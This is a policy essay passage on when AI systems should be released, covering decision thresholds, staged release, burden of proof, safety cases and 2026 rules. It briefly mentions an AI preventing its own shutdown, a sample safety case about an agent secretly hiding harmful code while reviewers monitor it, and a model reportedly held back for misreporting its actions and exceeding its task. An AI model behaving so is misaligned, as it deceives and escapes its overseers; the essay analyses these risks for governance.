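When lives are at stake, waiting can lead to deaths as well as missed improvements. Suppose some harm kills 1,000 people a year. A new system will halve annual deaths with probability q, and otherwise double them. A harmless one-year study would show which it will do. The table gives the number of deaths over ten years.

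| Policy | If the system is good | If the system is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Study it for a year, then release it only if it is good | 1,000 + 9 × 500 = 5,500 | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 |
| Release it now, with no way to undo the release | 10 × 500 = 5,000 | 10 × 2,000 = 20,000 |
| Release it now, and withdraw it after a year if it is bad | 10 × 500 = 5,000 | 2,000 + 9 × 1,000 = 11,000 |

Compared with studying first, immediate release saves 500 lives if the system is good. If it is bad and nobody can undo the release, it costs 10,000. Releasing it now is better only if

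500q > 10,000(1 − q),

which means q must be more than 10,000 / 10,500, or about 95 percent.

If people can withdraw a bad system after a year, immediate release costs only 1,000 extra lives when the system is bad. Releasing it now is then better if

500q > 1,000(1 − q),

so q must be more than 1,000 / 1,500, or about 67 percent. The evidence needed for release therefore depends on how easily someone can undo it. A regulator who is 80 percent sure that the system is good should wait in the first case and release it in the second. These figures are instances of the threshold for acting, L / (L + B), with the loss L much smaller when a mistake can be corrected.

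If the study takes five years, waiting means 2,500 more deaths if the system is good, and the thresholds fall to 80 percent without withdrawal and 29 percent with it. Demanding proof could mean waiting all ten years, since nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists or how long it would take to find.

The calculation assumes that a year of use would reveal a bad system and that withdrawing it would be easy. But a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and even an online service can be hard to withdraw if hospitals have dismissed the staff who used to do its work.

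### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

Kalra and Groves (2017) made a more detailed calculation for self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study, they compared allowing the cars on the road when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they used 500 scenarios, which differed in when the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them, and how quickly they improved.

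Over 15 years, early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios. Over 30 years, waiting never resulted in fewer deaths. At best the number was about the same, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

Part of this result follows from the way Kalra and Groves set up the comparison. If a car is safer than the driver it replaces, using it saves lives from the first day. Waiting could save more only if early release made later cars worse or less popular. Kalra and Groves expect the opposite, because cars on the road sooner can improve sooner. That is plausible for software that learns from driving, but it is still an assumption.

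The policy also requires someone to know that the cars are 10 percent safer. RAND's earlier work on mileage found that demonstrating even a 20 percent lower death rate would take billions of miles of driving. A regulator would have to rely on injuries, simulations and other indirect evidence, and might mistakenly release a car that was slightly more dangerous than human drivers. If the regulator could then withdraw the car, the calculation above suggests that the risk might be worth taking.

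### Compared with whom?

The main argument for early release is that an AI system should be compared with what people do now, not with a perfect system. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then the head of the US road safety agency, who said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. A regulator who delays a safer car to prevent the deaths it might cause also allows the deaths that the car would have prevented. The same is true of delaying a program like IDx-DR, which misses some cases of diabetic eye disease but catches others that might have gone unnoticed.

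This argument seems right as a reason not to demand perfection, but being better than the average human isn't always enough. In a region where 100,000 drivers cause 100 deaths a year, 10,000 reckless drivers might cause 50 of them and 90,000 careful drivers the other 50. Replacing all the drivers with self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than average would reduce the deaths to 90.

| Who switches to the car | Deaths a year |
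|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| Everyone | 90 |
| Only the reckless drivers | 9 + 50 = 59 |
| Only the careful drivers | 81 + 50 = 131 |

If only careful drivers switch to the safer-than-average car, 31 more people die each year. The system should therefore be compared with the people it will actually replace, and with other ways of reducing the harm. If a city could save more lives by lowering speed limits, deaths under the present limits are a poor reason to accept a dangerous car.

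### Replies to the case for early release

Adding up deaths also ignores who dies. A system that reduces deaths from 1,000 to 500 might save 900 people and kill 400 who would otherwise have lived. Some of the 400 may be pedestrians who never agreed to take part and gain little from the new cars. Their families can fairly ask why those pedestrians had to bear the risk. But the 900 have families too, and nobody can identify them because their deaths never happen. The objection supports compensating victims and protecting people who can't refuse the risk, but it doesn't show that waiting is fairer, because waiting also affects who dies.

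An early failure could also make people distrust later, better systems. Suppose, unrealistically, that self-driving cars could replace every driver at once, and that without them 35,000 people would die in crashes each year. Cars that are 10 percent safer are ready now, and cars that are 90 percent safer will be ready in five years. Releasing the first cars now saves 3,500 lives a year, or 17,500 over the five years. But if a scandal then keeps all self-driving cars off the road for a year, 31,500 people die whom the better cars would have saved. Early release would be a mistake if such a reaction were more than about 56 percent likely. Nobody knows how likely it is, and delaying a useful system could also damage trust in regulators.

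The most serious reply is that some losses are final, since withdrawing a bad system doesn't bring back the people it has killed. The example already counts those deaths, so this alone doesn't change the result. Finality matters more when a single failure could be enormous. Suppose a system is almost certain to save 500 lives in its first year, but has a small chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. A one-year study that would reveal the danger is worth doing if the chance of disaster is more than 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000. A disaster could also destroy the means of correcting it, for instance if an AI system prevented people from shutting it down, and then a policy of releasing systems and fixing their faults later would fail.

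### Staged release

In a staged release, a small group uses the system first. The developer sets conditions in advance for expanding the release or withdrawing the system. This limits the damage from a mistake while people learn things that no earlier study could have shown.

If only real use can show whether the earlier system, which either halves or doubles deaths, is good, one option is to release it to a tenth of the population for a year. If it is good, 950 people die in the first year and 500 in each of the next nine. If it is bad, 1,100 people die in the first year and 1,000 in each year after it is withdrawn.

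| Policy | Deaths over ten years if good | Deaths over ten years if bad |
|---|---|---|
| Never release it | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Release it to a tenth for a year, then expand or withdraw it | 5,450 | 10,100 |
| Release it to everyone, and withdraw it after a year if it is bad | 5,000 | 11,000 |

The limited release is better than none if 4,550q > 100(1 − q), which means q is more than about 2 percent. Releasing the system to everyone is better than the limited release only if q is more than 67 percent. Between those figures, the limited release saves the most lives on average. If a harmless study could give the same information, it would be better than a limited release whenever q was below 67 percent. Staged release is therefore most useful when studies can't reproduce real conditions.

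The first stage has to be large enough to show the harm. In this example, a tenth of the population would normally have 100 deaths in a year. With the system it would have either about 50 or about 200, which are easy to tell apart. A fault that killed one person in that group every ten years would probably go unnoticed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after a stage without any failures, the odds are only about even that a second stage with the same amount of use will also have none. A developer who expands from a thousand users to a million is assuming much more than the first stage showed.

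A limited release can also differ from a full one. The first users may be unusually careful, and attackers may not look for weaknesses until there are more people to steal from. Some problems appear only at scale, such as thousands of copies of a program making the same mistake on the same day. And a limited release does not protect against a disaster that a single copy could cause.

Proof can make a staged release safer even when nobody can prove that the system itself is good. If a warehouse tested a new route planner with a few robots in one aisle, verified braking code could keep them there whatever routes the planner produced.

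## Who should bear the burden of proof before release?

In a staged release, someone has to decide whether the first stage went well enough to start the second. If the results are unclear, that decision depends on which side bears the burden of proof and how strong the evidence has to be.

### When the evidence settles nothing

Who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a system is released, even when the evidence and the required confidence stay the same. Suppose a rule allows a medical chatbot to give dangerous advice in at most 1 percent of conversations, and its maker has seen no failures in 100 test conversations. By the rule of three, the maker can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 3 percent. If the maker has to show with 95 percent confidence that the chatbot meets the limit, it may not release the chatbot yet. If a regulator has to show with the same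 confidence that the chatbot breaks the limit, the maker may release it, because the tests found no failures.

Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that a system is safe enough, and let s be the standard of proof. If the developer bears the burden, it may release the system only if q ≥ s. If the regulator bears it, the regulator may block the system only if 1 − q ≥ s, or equivalently q ≤ 1 − s. The outcome depends on who bears the burden whenever q lies between 1 − s and s.

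| Standard of proof | Burden decides when the probability of safety is |
|---|---|
| More likely than not | exactly 50% |
| 75% | between 25% and 75% |
| 95% | between 5% and 95% |

Thin evidence usually leaves q in the middle. The burden of proof then rarely matters under the ordinary civil standard, but it decides almost every such case under a 95 percent standard.

The burden and standard of proof together set a threshold for acting. Requiring the developer to show a 95 percent probability of safety makes sense if the harm from a bad release would be 19 times the benefit of a good one. If the benefit would instead be 19 times the harm, it makes sense to require the regulator to show a 95 percent probability of danger.

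The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people collect. A company that needs permission to release a system has a reason to pay for tests. If the regulator has to prove danger, the company may be better off not testing, since the results could be used against it. Lawmakers can avoid this by splitting the burden, so that one side has to produce evidence and the other has to persuade the court.

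### The Post Office cases

In English criminal law, the burden of producing evidence can fall on people who can't get it. Until 2000, according to a UK government press release, anyone using a computer record as evidence had to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

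In the same period, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office had also lobbied for the change in the law, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 people in the previous 11 years. Solicitors Journal gives a figure of over 700, probably because it counts only the Post Office's own prosecutions.

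The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the presumption meant that the accused had to produce evidence of a fault in Horizon, and most of them could show only the missing money. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the Post Office had access to the system through Fujitsu but no matching duty to reveal what might be unreliable. In December 2019 the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls, as Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* explains.

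Presuming that a machine works can be reasonable, because trials would be very slow if someone had to prove that every clock and cash register worked. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) argues that presumptions cause injustice when they are unrealistic or when nobody could realistically rebut them. The presumption that Horizon worked may have been both unrealistic and impossible to rebut in practice. Suppose 10,000 branches use a system that correctly reports missing money at the 50 branches where the subpostmaster is stealing, and wrongly reports it at 0.5 percent of the other 9,950, which is also about 50 branches. The software is right about 99.5 percent of honest subpostmasters, but about half of the people it implicates are innocent.

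An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024, but it didn't cover everyone. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department had prosecuted about 100 more subpostmasters, and that reviews of those cases were still delayed in July 2026.

Reform of the presumption has been slow too. Members of the House of Lords tried to change it through a data bill. In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the subject in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). That consultation has closed, but the Solicitors Journal was still calling for reform in October 2025. In its response to the consultation, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in law enforcement, argued that developers and prosecutors should have to prove that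 systems are reliable, including facial recognition systems. It also wants prosecutors to accept that a system's known errors can help the defense.

### Reasons to put the burden on the developer

The Horizon case illustrates the argument from knowledge. A developer has the training data, test results and records of past failures, and can run more tests. Even a business customer may lack this information. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that companies building products on the most advanced models would benefit from developers' detailed safety arguments, which developers don't currently provide.

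The developer also has the most control. It can redesign a system, add safeguards or limit who uses it, while a regulator can often only allow or forbid what the developer offers.

A company can profit from releasing a system that harms other people. Suppose a release would earn the company $10 million but has a 30 percent chance of doing $50 million of damage to others. The expected damage is $15 million, so the release does more harm than good on average. The company still gains unless someone makes it pay for the damage, and a victim who can't prove what caused her loss may get nothing.

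*The Evidence Ladder* (2025) argues that the burden of proof for many AI systems is now reversed, because people have to show that a system harmed them while its seller rarely has to show that it works. One of its examples is Robert Williams, whom police arrested outside his home in Detroit because of a mistaken face recognition match. No witness or physical evidence connected him to the crime.

The paper proposes five levels of evidence: the developer's own tests, checks on past cases, an independent audit, a monitored trial in real use, and certification with continuing review. The developer always has to supply the evidence, but the level required depends on the stakes. A program that recommends products needs only the first or second level. One that screens job applicants needs an audit and a monitored trial, and one that decides who gets welfare payments also needs certification.

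These arguments don't all support the same rule. The developer's knowledge and control are good reasons to make it produce evidence, but a regulator could demand every test result and still have to prove that the system was dangerous. The argument about profit and harm supports a stronger rule. If a company gets most of the benefit and strangers bear most of the risk, it seems fair that the company should lose when the evidence is unclear.

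### Reasons to put it on whoever would restrict release

In a free society, people usually don't have to prove that something is harmless before they do it. Someone who wants to publish a book doesn't need to show that no reader will misuse it, and a government that wants to ban the book has to give a reason. Blocking an AI system restricts the people who want to use it as well as the company that made it. The argument for putting the burden of proof on those who want to block a release is strongest when the users bear the risk themselves, and much weaker when the system could injure people who never agreed to its use.

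Another argument against requiring proof is that it discourages innovation. Delaying a system harms the people who would have benefited from it, which is easy to overlook, and small companies may not be able to afford the tests. *The Evidence Ladder* accepts that the cost of testing is a problem and suggests shared test materials. It replies that new medicines and aircraft already have to be tested in stages, and that scandals over badly tested systems could make people distrust good ones. Even so, a demanding approval process could protect large companies from competition, since they can most easily afford it.

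The standard of proof should be one that someone could meet, such as a limit on the failure rate under stated conditions. Critics also object that a developer can't prove a system will never cause a disaster, so requiring such proof amounts to a ban. A regulator would be in a similar position if it had to prove that a system will cause a disaster that has never happened. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radioactive spill, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

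### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to guide decisions when evidence of danger is incomplete. In its weaker form, uncertainty isn't an excuse for inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an agreement among governments about the environment, limited this to cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. It didn't assign the burden of proof. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists and campaigners, went further and put that burden on whoever proposes an activity.

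The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because both acting and not acting can be dangerous. A regulator that had to avoid every uncertain harm could not approve IDx-DR, because it misses some cases of eye disease, and could not block it either, because other cases would then go undetected. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks of a new technology more easily than the risks they already live with.

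This is a good objection to applying the principle to every possible harm. Sunstein supports a narrower version for catastrophes, where waiting and learning may be valuable because nobody can undo a mistake. Even then, the cost of precaution still matters. Feakins and colleagues note that if a release had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm could appear infinite. They think the British rule about disproportionate cost eases this problem, but no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm, so the rule helps only if regulators give the catastrophe a finite weight or ignore extremely small probabilities.

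### The parts of a safety case

Developers in many industries meet the burden of proof with a safety case, the kind of structured argument on which Waymo bases each release. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they later spread to fields such as carmaking, healthcare and the safety of high-rise buildings. A host of the podcast The Safety of Work explains that regulators had too little knowledge and money to control safety themselves, so they made companies convince them that the risks were under control.

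Barrett and colleagues tried out their approach on an imaginary company that makes robots and wants an AI agent to write some of its code. They considered the risk of scheming, which means that the agent secretly works against the company while appearing to cooperate. A much simplified safety case, with invented test results, might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, the agent won't cause a robot to injure anyone by hiding harmful code in it |
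| Argument | Reviewers will catch harmful code before it reaches a robot, and the company will then shut the agent down |
| Evidence | Engineers hid 200 harmful changes in ordinary code, and the reviewers caught 197. A practice shutdown took four minutes |
| Known doubts | The agent may become more capable within the six months. It may do harm before anyone responds. Some of its code may be in robots that customers already own |

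The argument is needed because the evidence alone doesn't establish the claim. Catching 197 changes made by engineers supports the claim only if the agent is no better at hiding code than the engineers are. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published AI safety case for placing test results directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument to connect them.

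Engineers call the known doubts defeaters, because any of them could defeat the argument. The company can answer a defeater with evidence, change the system, or accept the remaining risk. For example, it could address the third doubt in the table by keeping the agent away from code that controls braking. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording how serious each doubt is and the reasons for raising or dismissing it, so that an outside reviewer can check whether the company dismissed it too easily.

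The type of safety argument a developer needs depends on what its system can do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of weaker models could argue that their models can't cause a catastrophe. Developers of more dangerous models would have to argue that safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause one. Anthropic thinks that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

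### Looking for confirmation

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them assume the system is safe and look for evidence to support that conclusion. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Royal Air Force had a safety case for the aircraft, written by the manufacturers for several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its base had not helped write it, and few of them knew it existed. It left 40 percent of the identified risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

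Haddon-Cave calls such safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" and recommends renaming them "risk cases". Writers would then argue that the risks are under control and list what still needs fixing, instead of arguing that the aircraft is safe. He still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly.

Other experts share the concern about bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists it among the criticisms made by Nancy Leveson, a prominent safety engineer, along with writing the argument after the system is finished. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without such bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some of the objections to safety cases but find this one credible.

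Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for AI are especially vulnerable because most of them cover only the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the start, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. Its safety case should record those decisions and stay up to date until the aircraft is retired.

Barrett and colleagues warn that companies now write safety cases under time pressure and with the help of AI, and that this can produce a coherent document that nobody really understands. They want the person who approves a release to show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests of these abilities but haven't tried them on anyone.

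A second team could write the strongest case against release. Some researchers have suggested pairing a safety case with a risk case in this way. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defense ministry has already rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases. Having someone whose job is to find the flaws matters more than what the document is called. A regulator shouldn't expect a developer to write both sides' arguments, just as courts don't expect this of a defendant.

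### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended. A model moves from research in isolated environments to use by employees and then to public release. It needs a safety review before each move, so within the company the burden of proof falls on the people who want to go ahead.

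In September, OpenAI called its safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new behavior emerges as models become more capable.

OpenAI recently held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its task without permission. This shows that bad test results can stop a release. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the model wouldn't have been good for users, so the company had a commercial reason to withhold it. A harder case would be a model that customers badly wanted and whose safety was uncertain.

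OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company doesn't release a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of its own leaders makes recommendations, management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The 2026 rules keep this internal structure. A burden of proof is much less useful when the company that bears it also decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

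### Laws, bills and promises

Governments and companies differ widely on who has to show what before a release. The table compares six of their positions.

| Rule or proposal | Who must show what | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approval of new medical devices | The maker shows that the device is safe and effective | Probable benefits outweigh probable risks | No release |
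| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements | Remaining risk is acceptable | No release, once the duties apply |
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers submit models for testing | Tests the body would update every quarter | Release, while review is voluntary |
| Amodei's aviation-style testing | The developer gets its model through tests and audits | "High standards of safety" | Depends on how the law treats a test without a clear result |
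| Anthropic's draft bill | The government shows a court that the model is dangerous | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | Release |
| White House Accord | Nobody has to show anything to a regulator | Standards the companies are still setting | The company decides |

The rules for medical devices put the heaviest burden on the developer. The maker of IDx-DR had to run its clinical trial under these rules. Makers of many other devices can get permission more easily, by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

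The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also puts the burden on the provider. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing, and requires good data, human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring after release. For most of these uses, though, providers check their own compliance.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. For now, someone rejected by hiring software can contest the decision under the GDPR, but the AI Act doesn't require the software's maker to show beforehand that it works.

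The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers have to assess and reduce serious risks but don't need a regulator's approval before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with these rules and with a similar law in California.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body. According to Business Standard, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and he suggested that review could later become compulsory. The body would test for hacking ability, biological threats and attempts to get around safeguards. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Thirty days is long enough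 to run many automated tests but too short to find failures that appear only after months of use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a stricter system. In a June essay reported by Turan (2026), he compares advanced models to airplanes and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if a model doesn't meet high standards in compulsory tests. Depending on how such a law is worded, an unclear test result could allow a release, if the government may block only models that fail, or prevent it, if models must pass before release. OpenAI has also asked for compulsory national rules and supports California bills on independent assessments and standards for auditors.

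Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is closer to the first version. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government would have to prove the risk in court and that outside evaluators wouldn't need a license. Anthropic has said it will rewrite a part of the bill that would override some state laws.

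The bill splits the burden between developers and the government. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators, so the government would have far more information than the subpostmasters did. But it would still have to persuade a judge, and the word "imminently" could make that very hard. Suppose a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the bill's figure of 50, yet a court might well decide that such an unlikely disaster isn't imminent. The requirement protects companies from officials who act on vague fears, but it also favors release when evidence is thin, even if the possible harm is enormous.

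The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls inside the company, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. The auditors will assess whether a company's controls work, but they have no power to stop a release.

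Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on December 31 and release a new model the next day without having missed a deadline.
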